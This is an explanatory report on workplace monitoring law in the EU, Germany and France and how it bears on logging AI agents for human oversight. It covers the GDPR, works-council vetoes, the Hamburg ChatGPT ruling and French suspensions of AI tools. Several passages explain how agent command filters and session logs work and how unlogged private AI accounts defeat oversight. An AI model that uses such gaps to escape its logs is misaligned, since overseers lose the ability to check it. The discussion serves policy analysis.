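# Worker Resistance to AI Monitoring, and What It Means for Human Oversight of AI

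## What counts as monitoring at work, and how workers can stop it

Workplace monitoring means recording what people do at work so that someone else can check it. Foremen and punch clocks once did most of this. Employers now use software that logs working hours, reads door cards, films shop floors, lists the websites staff visit and, in some firms, scores the tone of their phone calls. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines digital monitoring as using digital tools to collect and process information to influence and manage the people it comes from.

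Companies have lately begun to monitor AI agents as well. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools on a person's instructions, and an employer who lets one work on company systems wants a record of what it did. Such records are a large part of human oversight, the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. They also tend to show what the person instructing the agent did, and that person is usually an employee. Employees have long fought over recordings of their work, and the history of those fights bears on when workers can keep the new tools out or force changes to them.

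### Tools that watch workers, AI agents, or both

Here, a monitoring tool is software that records or analyses what workers or AI systems do so that someone else can check it. Some tools monitor workers, such as a program on a remote employee's laptop that logs keystrokes and takes a screenshot every few minutes. Others monitor AI agents, such as a filter that reads each command an agent is about to run overnight and holds back any that would delete a database. Nobody is at the keyboard while the agent runs, so the filter's records contain almost nothing about any employee.

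A session log, the stored record of one working session with an AI agent, can be used to monitor both the agent and the worker. It shows the worker's instructions and approvals next to the agent's actions. If a coding agent wipes a folder and the security team opens the log to find out why, the team will also learn that the programmer approved the command at 11:40 p.m., two seconds after it appeared.

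This overlap predates AI agents. In a 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data-protection regulators, considered a similar case. An employer installs an appliance that decrypts network traffic to look for malicious software, but the appliance can also record everything each employee does online. The regulators accepted the security purpose but objected to the permanent record. They recommended configuring the appliance to store nothing unless it detects an incident, excluding banking and health websites, and publishing rules on who may open the logs and why. They also noted that ordinary online document editors and calendars can log their users in great detail, so an employer can monitor workers without buying a monitoring product.

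Applying that reasoning to session logs is an inference, since the regulators were writing before companies had AI agents to log, but it seems fairly safe. The harder problem is that the Joint Research Centre's definition depends on purpose. A session log kept only to debug an agent falls outside it until a manager opens the log to see how hard the programmer works. Employees who object to a log are often objecting to that later use.

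### How common monitoring is

Most monitoring goes ahead. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) offers the best comparison between Europe and the United States. It is based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. About 90 per cent of the American managers worked at firms with software for monitoring workers, against 67 per cent in the four European countries and 32 per cent in Japan. The OECD counted generously, including any firm with at least one of seven kinds of monitoring tool. A program that records working time was enough, and the tools did not have to use AI.

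The gap is wider for more intrusive kinds of monitoring. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, 55 per cent of firms in the United States monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 per cent in Europe and 8 per cent in Japan.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture for Europe, based on telephone interviews with 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The table shows the share of workers who said their employer used digital tools to monitor each item.

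| What the employer monitors | EU | Germany | France | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 37% | 41% | 33% | 37% | 24% |
| Entry, exit or movement (e.g. swipe cards) | 36% | 30% | 37% | 41% | 23% |
| Internet use | 14% | 9% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Activity, through cameras | 14% | 5% | 10% | 39% | 5% |
| Calls or emails | 12% | 11% | 11% | 19% | 6% |
| Keystrokes, screen or document use | 11% | 8% | 16% | 10% | 9% |

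These are probably underestimates, because people can only report monitoring they know about, and only about half of the respondents said their employer had explicitly told them about it. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions could be one reason for the low German figures. The table partly supports this. German workers report cameras and keystroke logging less often than the EU average and the recording of hours more often, which is roughly what one would expect if German law blocked intrusive tools and allowed mild ones. France has twice Germany's rate of computer monitoring, and French staff bodies have weaker rights to block a tool. But Sweden and Germany have similar rates of camera and computer monitoring, and employers in both countries differ from French ones in many ways besides the law, so I would not rely on a comparison of a few national averages.

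Other official surveys give very different totals. Most of them count algorithmic management, meaning any software that automates or supports a manager's tasks, including tools that only draw up rosters. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), lists one survey in which 42.3 per cent of EU workers are affected, another with 51.3 per cent, and a survey of firms in which only 14.5 per cent use such software. It attributes the differences to the surveys' wording, the items they covered and who answered. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the newest figures, from an October 2026 Eurobarometer poll of small and mid-sized EU firms. In that poll, 42 per cent of firms used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their uses. The paper's wording leaves open whether the 36 per cent is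 a share of all the firms or only of the users. If only of the users, it comes to about 15 per cent of all the firms.

In the OECD survey, managers at firms without any algorithmic management most often gave cost as the reason. Staff resistance was the second most common reason in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan, while in the United States it was a lack of skills. Only about a fifth of the European firms had no algorithmic management, so resistance kept the software out altogether at less than a fifth of them. These answers do not cover firms that, for example, bought a scheduling program but dropped a camera system after a dispute with staff, and such cases may well be more common.

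### What EU data law requires of the employer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, covers employees' data like anyone else's. It allows monitoring under certain conditions, which are at issue in several European disputes.

The employer first needs one of the regulation's six lawful grounds for using personal data: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of whoever uses the data. Payroll rests on contract and tax law, but monitoring usually has to rest on legitimate interests. According to the Article 29 Working Party, this means that the purpose must be legitimate, the tool must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose, and the employer must choose the least intrusive method that will achieve it. Employers can help their case by keeping monitoring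 out of break rooms and private files, or by sampling instead of recording all the time.

Consent is rarely a valid legal basis for monitoring workers. Employees depend on their employer and can seldom refuse, say, workplace cameras without fearing the consequences, so their consent is not free and is therefore invalid, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the common guidance of the EU's national regulators. The Board allows exceptions where refusing has no adverse consequences, such as when a film crew shoots in an office and anyone who prefers not to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Greece's regulator fined the accountancy firm PwC €150,000 under this rule, according to the law firm Blake Morgan. The regulator also held that an employer may not shift the burden to staff by having them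 declare the legal basis appropriate, according to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*.

This rule protects workers from being pressured into consenting, but it also makes one worker's refusal rather weak, because the employer never needed consent. Workers may object when an employer uses their data on the ground of legitimate interests, but the employer may carry on if it can show compelling reasons. This is one reason workers who want to stop a tool mostly act through a collective body.

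Two further principles govern the data itself. Under data minimisation, the employer may use only the personal data that the stated purpose needs. The Working Party considered software that logs home workers' keystrokes and mouse movements, captures their screens and switches on their webcams. It called this disproportionate and thought an employer very unlikely to have a lawful ground for it. Under purpose limitation, nobody may reuse data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose it was collected for. The Working Party's example is a system that a company installs to protect its property and then uses to check how available, productive and friendly to customers its employees are. Purpose limitation is the harder principle to apply to session logs, because a log used to explain an agent's mistake could also be used to assess the person directing the agent.

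Before starting any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must also carry out an impact assessment, which analyses the risks and the measures to reduce them. If the risk would still be high with those measures in place, the employer must consult the regulator first. In non-binding advice, the Working Party recommended that a representative sample of employees help judge whether the monitoring is necessary, reasoning that IT staff usually draft these policies and think mainly of security.

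Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system may comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, because the regulation protects data rather than working conditions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI, and the EU's directive on platform work covers only platform workers. At the end of November 2026, the Commission's vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped that a proposed Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management would be adopted in early December.

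Meanwhile, the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study covered in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026). Uber drivers, for instance, have used their right to see their own data in disputes over working conditions. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), and they must still negotiate the text with the European Parliament.

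### The routes open to workers

Workers have seven main ways to stop or reshape a monitoring tool. The list starts with the one that gives workers themselves the most legal power.

1. A statutory veto. German law requires the consent of the works council, a body that a company's employees elect, before an employer introduces certain monitoring technology. A ruling can replace the consent. This is co-determination.
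2. Mandatory consultation. The employer must inform worker representatives and hear their opinion before deciding, and may then go ahead against it. The force lies in the timing: French courts have suspended AI tools at employers that had not finished consulting. Consultation can also be thin. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers, and TUAC notes that they mostly consulted managers.
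3. An outright ban. The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition at work, meaning the inference of people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as face or voice. No works council can consent to what the law forbids, so a ban is stronger than a veto. But workers do not control it. They can report a breach and wait for an authority to act.
4. A regulator's fine. One employee's complaint can be enough to start an investigation, though the money usually comes due long after the tool went live. France's fine over Amazon's warehouse scanners belongs here.
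5. Union bargaining. In the United States, which has no works councils with a veto, an employer must bargain with a recognised union over working conditions but need not reach agreement. What the two sides do sign binds both. Bargaining can let monitoring in as well as keep it out, and airlines analyse flight data under agreements with their pilots' unions.
6. Protest. Petitions, leaks to the press and threats to quit have no legal force, and they depend on how much the employer needs its staff's goodwill. Software engineers are better placed here than warehouse workers.
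7. Evasion. A worker buys a gadget that jiggles the mouse, moves a conversation to a private phone, or runs the AI tool from a personal account.

Evasion is the hardest of the seven for an employer to notice, because it leaves the tool in place but makes its records unreliable. It should also be the most worrying to anyone who wants logs for human oversight, because a log of an AI agent is of little use if staff do their riskier work with a different agent. The Article 29 Working Party described a related danger in 2017. People who know that software is watching them feel pressure to conform so that they don't show up as an anomaly, and they may become less willing to report a superior's wrongdoing if they doubt they can do it anonymously.

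## The German works council's veto and the Hamburg ChatGPT ruling

The German works council's veto over monitoring tools comes from section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the statute that governs dealings between employers and works councils. Section 87 lists the matters that need the council's consent, such as working hours, and no. 6 covers the introduction and use of technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The veto exists only where employees have elected a council, and most private-sector employees in Germany work at firms without one.

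### What "designed to monitor" means

Since 1975, German courts have read the clause broadly, treating a device as designed to monitor if it is objectively capable of collecting information about an employee's behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intends. Taken literally, the clause would cover little more than time clocks and cameras.

The *Beschluss vom 16. Juli 2024* of Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) shows how the test works. A clothing chain wanted staff in one of its shops to talk to each other over about 34 wireless headsets, all on the same line. The system could not record speech. Staff took any headset each morning, and nobody noted who had which.

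The court first looked for a device that collects information by itself, and found one: the software digitised and transmitted speech, and it registered when each headset connected. The information must also be traceable to individuals. IT staff in Dublin could see the connection data in a web portal but could not tell who was wearing which headset, so those data did not count. (The court makes an exception where pressure on a group reaches every member, as it once found for teams of six to eight people on a shared piece rate. A whole shop was too large and too loosely connected for that.)

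The court found that the headset system amounted to monitoring, even though it stored nothing, because supervisors could listen in at any time and recognise a speaker by voice, by what was said or by looking at the rota. Workers could not avoid this by taking the headset off, since a worker who went silent would seem not to be working.

The veto has no lower limit either. In the case behind the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 23. Oktober 2018*, an employer had moved its attendance list from paper to Microsoft Excel. The employer asked whether everyday software should be exempt from the veto unless it crossed some threshold of seriousness. The court thought the answer was so obviously no that it refused to hear the appeal. Any program that holds attendance data in digital form makes them available for further processing, which an employer could use to monitor people.

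The court reads the clause this widely because employees often cannot notice technical data collection and usually cannot avoid it. The veto protects them from intrusions that the employer's interests do not justify. In practice, almost any program in which employees have named accounts needs the council's consent. Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues expect the clause to cover most stand-alone AI systems and most AI components inside other software (*Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a 2026 guide from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital companies).

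### What happens when the two sides disagree

"Veto" is slightly misleading, because the works council cannot block a tool indefinitely. If talks fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members, and they agree on a neutral chair or have the labour court appoint one. The members first vote without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and hold a second vote that includes the chair. The committee's ruling replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach, although either can ask a court to overturn it for exceeding the committee's discretion. The employer pays the committee's costs.

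The council's power is therefore to force a negotiation and, if that fails, a ruling by a body the employer does not control. That ruling may well allow the tool but restrict what managers can do with its data. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend that firms settle on a list of acceptable conciliation chairs in advance and approach them in order of availability. They also recommend mediation, which they consider much faster and cheaper than conciliation.

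An employer that goes ahead without consent or a committee ruling risks an injunction. In the headset case, the shop's works council asked for one, with a penalty for each breach. It lost, although the court agreed that the headsets needed a council's consent. Because the chain ran the system centrally from Dublin, the right belonged to the central works council, which represents staff at all the company's sites and had already signed an agreement on the headsets in 2021. The last court ruled in July 2024, more than two years after the first ruling in December 2021.

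A bypassed works council can have the unlawful situation ended, but under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 23. März 2021* it cannot make the employer reverse the consequences. Another line of case law gives individual employees some help. If the employer skipped the council, a measure that puts employees at a disadvantage has no effect on them, so they need not, for example, follow an instruction to use the tool.

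According to Gehrmann and colleagues, the Federal Labour Court held in June 2023 that an employer may use monitoring data as evidence in court even if it collected them in breach of its agreement with the works council. The employer and the council cannot validly agree to exclude such evidence, and only a breach of data-protection law can make it unusable. The agreement may therefore protect an employee facing dismissal less than its wording suggests.

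### The Hamburg ruling

On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court issued the first German decision on whether the veto covers generative AI (case 24 BVGa 1/24). The employer, a global manufacturer of medical technology, had opened access to ChatGPT on its computers and published guidelines on its intranet that encouraged staff to use generative AI. Use was voluntary, and staff used the chatbot in a web browser through private accounts that they set up and paid for themselves. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the company did not know who had an account, when they used it or what they typed. It did ask staff to label work that they had produced with AI.

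On 18 December 2023 the works council demanded by email that the company block ChatGPT and similar programs until the two sides reached an agreement on AI. It also wanted the guidelines taken down. When the company refused, the council applied for a temporary injunction, and the court rejected every part of the application less than a month after the email.

The council relied on several clauses of section 87. No. 1 covers rules on order and conduct in the workplace, meaning how employees live and work alongside each other. The court found that the guidelines instead told employees how to do their work, which an employer may decide alone. No. 7 concerns health protection. The council argued that AI would cause mental stress but showed no concrete danger. Section 90 also gave the council a right to be informed and consulted before the company introduced AI. The court did not decide whether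 the company had breached this right, because a single breach would not have justified a ban.

On no. 6, the monitoring clause, the court's reasoning had three parts:

- The browser is a monitoring device, because it stores a history of the websites an employee has visited. But as Rödl & Partner's *AI systems in the employment relationship* (2024) explains, a group-wide works agreement already covered browsers, so the council had used up its right on that point.
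- The court assumed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, records what employees do with it. The employer had no access to those records, however, and so could not put employees under the pressure that the clause is meant to prevent.
- The duty to label AI-assisted work does tell the employer something. But employees attach the labels by hand, and no technical device collects the information.

The point about OpenAI's records is open to challenge. In 1987 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer cannot avoid the veto simply by having another company process the data. It went further in 2004, in a case about staff who had to pass a customer's fingerprint scanner, holding that the veto applies whether or not the employer itself can access the data. The cases may differ because the Hamburg employees could choose whether to use ChatGPT, but the Hamburg court did not rely on that distinction.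 Its ruling also binds only the parties, because it is a first-instance decision on an urgent application. Most German commentators nonetheless found the result convincing, and Gehrmann and colleagues still cited it in 2026 as their example of AI use that is not subject to the veto.

Commentators also mostly agree on the ruling's limits. Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council* points out that an employer could use company accounts to see how staff use ChatGPT, so the outcome would probably change if staff had to use such accounts. Fingerle and Schubert compare that situation to the introduction of Microsoft Office 365, where the council does have a say.

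### Avoiding the veto by not looking

Advisers to employers quickly turned the ruling into practical guidance. According to HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024), a company can let staff use ChatGPT without the council's consent if staff use private accounts and the company installs no software locally, does not monitor network traffic and has no contract with OpenAI for log data. Under these conditions, the company avoids the veto because it cannot monitor how staff use ChatGPT.

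This is an odd result for a rule about monitoring. If an engineer at the medical-technology firm pasted patient data into ChatGPT, or copied a wrong dosage from it into a manual, the firm would have no record of what happened, how often it had happened before or who else had done it. OpenAI, meanwhile, might hold a detailed record under the engineer's own name. The employee avoids monitoring by the employer but doesn't gain much privacy, and the firm gives up a large part of its human oversight.

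The veto still allows oversight. A company that wants logs can provide its own accounts and negotiate over them with the works council, and many do. But under the Hamburg ruling, a company can avoid the time and concessions this takes by having staff use their own accounts, which it cannot monitor. Negotiation is hardest for firms on bad terms with their council, and those may be the firms where staff most need protection. Relying on employees' own accounts also suits a chatbot in a browser much better than an AI agent, which needs access to the company's own systems.

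Since April 2024, all staff at the University of Hamburg have been able to use a version of ChatGPT through one central university account, after logging in with their university ID. The university says that it neither stores nor analyses what they type or how much they use the system. It did not involve its staff council, the public-sector counterpart of a works council, arguing that the system cannot monitor anyone. This arrangement protects employees far better than private accounts do, but it is no better for oversight because it leaves no record of what the AI was asked or answered.

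Courts could ease the consent requirement for systems that let employers see what staff do by asking how likely monitoring is. The administrative courts, which hear disputes over staff councils, have begun to do this. In November 2019 the Berlin administrative court held that software does not need a staff council's consent merely because it keeps technical logs, and that there must be concrete signs that management might misuse them. The Federal Administrative Court took a similar approach in May 2023 to public bodies' Facebook and Instagram pages, where users' comments can reveal how an employee behaved. It asked whether a reasonable observer would have grounds to fear monitoring.

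If the labour courts followed the Federal Administrative Court, a private employer could keep security logs without first getting the works council's agreement, as long as nothing suggested that managers would use them to assess staff. The Federal Labour Court has shown no sign of doing so. Its headset decision came 14 months after the Federal Administrative Court's decision and repeated the old test, under which a log that lists each employee's AI use by name almost certainly needs the works council's consent.

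### What a council cannot demand, and what it cannot permit

Councils often ask for clauses on how long and where a system stores personal data. Gehrmann and colleagues report that in *5 TaBV 4/24*, decided on 5 December 2024, the Hesse Regional Labour Court held that data-protection law is not part of the enforceable co-determination under no. 6. A council can still insist on limits to what managers may learn about individual employees, but it cannot use the monitoring clause to force data-protection rules on the employer. The employer may agree to such rules voluntarily.

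The distinction between data protection and monitoring is clear in principle but hard to apply in practice. If a system deletes its logs after seven days, nobody can use them in an annual appraisal, so a deletion period also limits monitoring. A council that wants a deletion period would probably do better to argue that it limits monitoring than to cite the GDPR.

Two weeks after the Hesse decision, the EU Court of Justice dealt with the opposite problem in case C-65/23, where an employer claimed too much under an agreement. A German company wanted to test Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and had a works agreement that let it send certain employee data to its parent company in the United States. The company sent more data than the agreement listed, including salary and tax details. An employee who chaired the works council sued.

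The GDPR allows works agreements to set more specific rules for employees' data, but the Court of Justice held that these agreements must also satisfy the GDPR's general requirements, such as data minimisation and a lawful ground. German companies had often treated a works agreement as a sufficient legal basis. National courts must be able to review fully whether the use of the data is necessary, even if the employer and works council agreed that it was. In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee in the case €200 for losing control of his data.

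In its *Beschluss vom 25. April 2017*, Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) considered an agreement on "workload statistics", under which software would permanently record, store and analyse employees' individual work steps throughout their working time. The court classed this as a serious intrusion, and a works council's consent does not make such an intrusion lawful. An employer that wants detailed logs therefore has to persuade the council and also be ready to defend the logs in court.

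### The AI expert and what AI agreements contain

Since 2021, section 80(3) of the Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer cannot object that the council already knows enough or that the company has its own specialists. The two sides must still agree on the person, the scope of the work and the cost, and if they fail, the council can ask the labour court to replace the employer's consent. When the government drafted the rule, it assumed one day's work at €833. That is enough for a briefing on a chatbot but hardly for an examination of a complex system, though councils can negotiate for more.

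Many companies try to settle the procedure once by signing a framework agreement on AI, which is voluntary on both sides, and then handle individual systems under it. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a traffic-light scheme. The employer only has to inform the council before introducing green systems, which carry minimal risk. Yellow systems need approval from a joint or internal AI committee, and red ones, which carry high risk, need approval from the central works council. For each system, the employer fills in a standard profile that states its purpose, how it works, which data it uses and what effects it should have on staff. Other common clauses allow a trial run before the final decision, exempt minor changes such as bug fixes, and set an expiry date with a review.

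The clauses on monitoring matter most here, and they typically do some or all of the following:

- rule out using the system's data to assess performance or conduct, or allow it only under stated conditions
- commit the employer not to analyse what employees type into an AI tool in order to assess them
- let the council inspect log data to check that the employer is keeping to the agreement, though the council must itself respect data minimisation
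- require a new round of talks if the system changes substantially

The commitment on what employees type fills a gap, because Gehrmann and colleagues consider it unsettled whether an employer may evaluate inputs that an AI system has stored as training data. They also warn that other kinds of AI can search emails and log files to check on staff. They expect the AI Act to class most such systems as high-risk, which brings extra duties for the employer.

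An agreement of this kind serves oversight better than private accounts do, because the company gets its records and the council has a say in who opens them and why. Its weakness is that, under the 2023 ruling on evidence, an employer that breaks the agreement can still use in court what it finds.

### Too much power or too little

Employers complain mainly about delay and overreach. The law firm Luther argues that the Federal Labour Court has misread the word "designed" for decades, so that every piece of software falls under the clause. In its view, companies introduce products like Office 365 and Microsoft Teams to make work easier, and some councils use their veto to obstruct on principle. Bitkom (2023) asked the Bundestag to restrict no. 6 to cases where the employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. It thought existing rules covered AI well enough and saw no need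 for new ones.

The Excel case lends the complaint some support. The employer and its council were in court from October 2016 to October 2018 over a spreadsheet that replaced a handwritten list. But under Bitkom's remedy, an employer could collect whatever it liked, and the council would gain a say only once someone used the data against staff. Employees would rarely know when that had happened. The present test avoids this problem because it depends on what a system can do, which a council can find out from the manual, rather than on what a manager intends.

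Trade unions think these rights are too weak. In 2022 the German trade union confederation, the DGB, published its own draft of a new Works Constitution Act, with wider enforceable rights, including a say on data protection. The rulings since then have made its case easier to argue. Under the Hamburg decision, a company can change how thousands of people work, using a tool that records them in detail, and only has to inform and consult the council. Under the Hesse decision, a council can't insist on rules for the data even when it has a veto. And because the veto applies to monitoring, councils have little power over what worries many employees more about AI, such as losing their jobs or skills. They have to raise those worries through weaker rights, or bargain hard over the monitoring clause and trade their consent for something else. This tactic may explain some of the obstruction that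 Luther complains about.

EU law is unlikely to shift the balance between these positions much. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation requiring employers to consult workers before introducing or updating algorithmic systems that affect pay, evaluation, working hours or task allocation. In German companies with a works council, that would add little to the consultation that section 90 already requires.

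## French courts that suspended AI tools until staff were consulted

French works councils have a right to be consulted but lack the veto that German councils have. Since early 2025, however, French judges have ordered several employers, including the public broadcaster France Télévisions, to stop introducing AI tools until they had properly consulted their councils.

### The right to be asked first

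In French companies with at least 50 employees, Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code requires the employer to inform and consult the works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), on the organisation and running of the business. The listed subjects include "the introduction of new technologies" and any major change that alters health and safety or working conditions.

The employer must consult the council before making its decision. It has to give the council precise written information, enough time to examine it, and reasoned answers to its observations. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, consultation can delay a project by one month, or two if the council brings in an expert. A council that finds the information inadequate can ask a judge to order the employer to provide the missing documents, but the request does not by itself extend the deadline.

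A council can appoint an expert when the employer introduces a new technology or plans a major change to working conditions. The employer pays 80 per cent of the cost and the council 20 per cent, according to a guide by Solidaires, a French trade union federation. The guide openly recommends experts partly because they slow projects down. But a council can act too early or too late. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), France's highest civil court upheld the cancellation of an expert's appointment at the online media company Konbini because the planned staff cuts were still only an outline when the council voted. The case did not involve AI, but the rule on major changes is the same. Solidaires also warns that once a tool is in place, a court may refuse an expert on the ground that its introduction is already over.

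French employers must consult the works council before introducing a tool, while its advice can still influence the decision, even though that advice is not binding. If a company rolls out the tool first, the council can go to an urgent-applications judge, who can end a "manifestly unlawful disturbance". Case law lets this judge order the missing consultation, suspend the project in the meantime and attach a daily penalty. Obstructing a council is also a criminal offence, but suspension is probably the greater threat to most employers, since the fine is €7,500, which Solidaires considers too little to worry a large company.

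### Five rulings against employers

The first of these cases began in January 2024, when a company presented its CSE with a plan to deploy several applications that used AI. The council asked several times to be consulted and eventually went to court in Nanterre. The company then opened a consultation, but insisted that it did not have to because it was only testing the tools. Staff were already using them, so the council asked the court to suspend the project. According to the law firm Ogletree, everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, and the company had trained its whole communications department to use Synthesia, which generates videos.

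On 14 February 2025 the Nanterre judge held that this "pilot phase" was a first stage of implementation. An experiment that helps an employer work out a proposal needs no consultation, but here all the employees concerned were using the tools, at least in part, for their real work. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages. The judge also set a penalty of €1,000 per day for each violation, while the council had asked for €50,000 a day. Ogletree reports that the penalty could run for 90 days, but the labour-law weekly Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports 900. The judge rejected the company's argument that the council's two months were up, because the consultation was still open on the day the council went to court.

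The next suspension came in Créteil on 15 July 2025, against a trade-press publisher. It had given staff tools that polished the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. Management had repeatedly refused the CSE's requests to negotiate a framework for using AI. The judge considered it beyond serious dispute that AI is a new technology and that these tools could affect journalists' working conditions. According to *L'IA suspendue*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, this was the first time a French judge had expressly classed an AI tool as a "new technology" under Article L. 2312-8. The judge suspended the tools but let the company's working groups on AI keep studying the technology.

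The France Télévisions case concerned two tools, and the court treated them differently. MedIAGen was a secure platform where staff could use commercial generative AI and build their own assistants for particular tasks. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the broadcaster now wanted to offer it to everyone. Raiponse was a chatbot that had answered personnel questions since November 2022, and the company had just moved it to a large language model.

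In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge compared the present law with the text in force until 2018, which required consultation only on important projects likely to affect matters such as jobs, pay or training. The present law simply mentions new technologies, so in her view it is enough that a technology could affect workers' situation. MedIAGen met this test because the company had promised greater efficiency in its own documents and users could automate everyday tasks with the tool. It made no difference that use was optional or that 800 people already had access, since the company had not consulted the council in 2024 either. She suspended MedIAGen's rollout, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months. She let Raiponse continue because the council had given its opinion on the first version in 2022 and the second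 mainly added topics and documents. She refused the council damages because the company's duty to consult had been open to serious dispute.

France Télévisions had built MedIAGen to protect its data after noticing more and more connections from work computers to AI companies' websites. The ruling therefore suspended the tool that the employer could secure, while staff could keep using the public sites unless the company blocked them. This resembles the result in Hamburg, where private ChatGPT accounts needed nobody's consent. The harm is smaller in France, because the employer can end the suspension with a consultation that takes a month or two.

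The fourth case came closest to monitoring. Staff in two business units of CS Group France, an IT company with 2,241 employees, used software called Whoz to record their skills and generate CVs. The Whoz licence was due to expire in November 2025, and management chose two replacements, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. Management informed the central CSE on 17 September 2025 but refused to consult it, arguing that the new programs only continued what Whoz did.

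The judge in Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) agreed that Whoz had already used AI and that the new programs' functions did not go substantially further. But they would affect all staff instead of two units, and management had told the council that adoption would be "inevitable". Management had also said that managers would use the data in annual reviews, which they had not done with Whoz. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended both programs. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day for at most 90 days.

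On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal (case 25/13232) suspended a specialist media company's AI tools until consultation with its workers' council was complete. According to Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), the company had an IT policy regulating the use of general tools such as ChatGPT, and had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet to transcribe recordings, rephrase texts and suggest headlines. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere and some employees have already used AI on their own initiative. The facts closely resemble those in Créteil, and this may be the same dispute on appeal, in which case the five rulings involve four companies.

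### The Copilot trial

Between the last two of these rulings, on 10 February 2026, a Paris judge instead ruled for the employer. The company was offering Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, to volunteers for four months, with training. The CSE had appointed an expert, arguing that the trial was a major change to working conditions. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* describes two reasons for the ruling, either of which would have been sufficient. The first was that the trial was short and voluntary, and the employer had not yet decided on a real rollout. The second was that the effects were too slight or too speculative, since the assistant was not tied to particular tasks or jobs and left the organisation of work unchanged, and the CSE's fears about deskilling and job losses were hypothetical. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a health risk.

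### What makes the difference

Most of the rulings fit a fairly simple test. An employer must consult the CSE if a tool, or a new use of an old tool, could foreseeably affect how employees work or how managers assess them, and if the employer has in practice already decided to introduce it. Judges look at the employer's actions to determine whether it has decided. Training a whole department or announcing that adoption is inevitable suggests that it has, while a short trial with volunteers suggests that it might still drop the tool.

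In an earlier order, of 16 January 2024, a Paris judge required an employer to consult the council about a temporary trial of a platform because, according to Semaine sociale Lamy, the employer had already decided to introduce a new system of that kind. So even a small trial can require prior consultation if the only open question is which product to buy.

The test does not reconcile all the rulings. The Paris court suspended MedIAGen because of its possible effects and considered it irrelevant that use was optional. Five months later, the same court found Copilot's possible effects too hypothetical and counted the use of volunteers in the employer's favour. Both tools gave office workers a general-purpose chatbot. The Copilot trial explains part of the difference. So does the legal ground, since the Copilot council relied on a major change to working conditions, while the France Télévisions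 council also relied on new technology. But both grounds appear in the same sentence of the Labour Code, and it would be odd if a council's success depended on which of them it cited.

Lawyers disagree about when new technology requires consultation. Solidaires treats "new technology" as a ground of its own, with no need to show any effect on health, safety or working conditions. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau objects that the France Télévisions judge ordered consultation on a mere suspicion of risk, although the platform had been in use for months and the council could have looked for its effects by then. He accepts that a council need only show a foreseeable risk, and that late consultation makes sense for software but not for an office move, because an employer can switch software off. His objection has some force, but a council that hasn't yet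 seen the documents may struggle to identify those effects.

A second problem is deciding when an upgrade counts as new technology. The Paris judge let Raiponse move to a large language model because the company had introduced no new technology, while the Nanterre judge found "new technologies" in software that did little more than its predecessor. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that effects on employees now matter more than technical novelty. That seems right and explains both results, although it makes the word "new" almost irrelevant. Higher courts could still change this, since all of these decisions except the appeal ruling are urgent orders by first-instance judges.

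### What a council gains from delay

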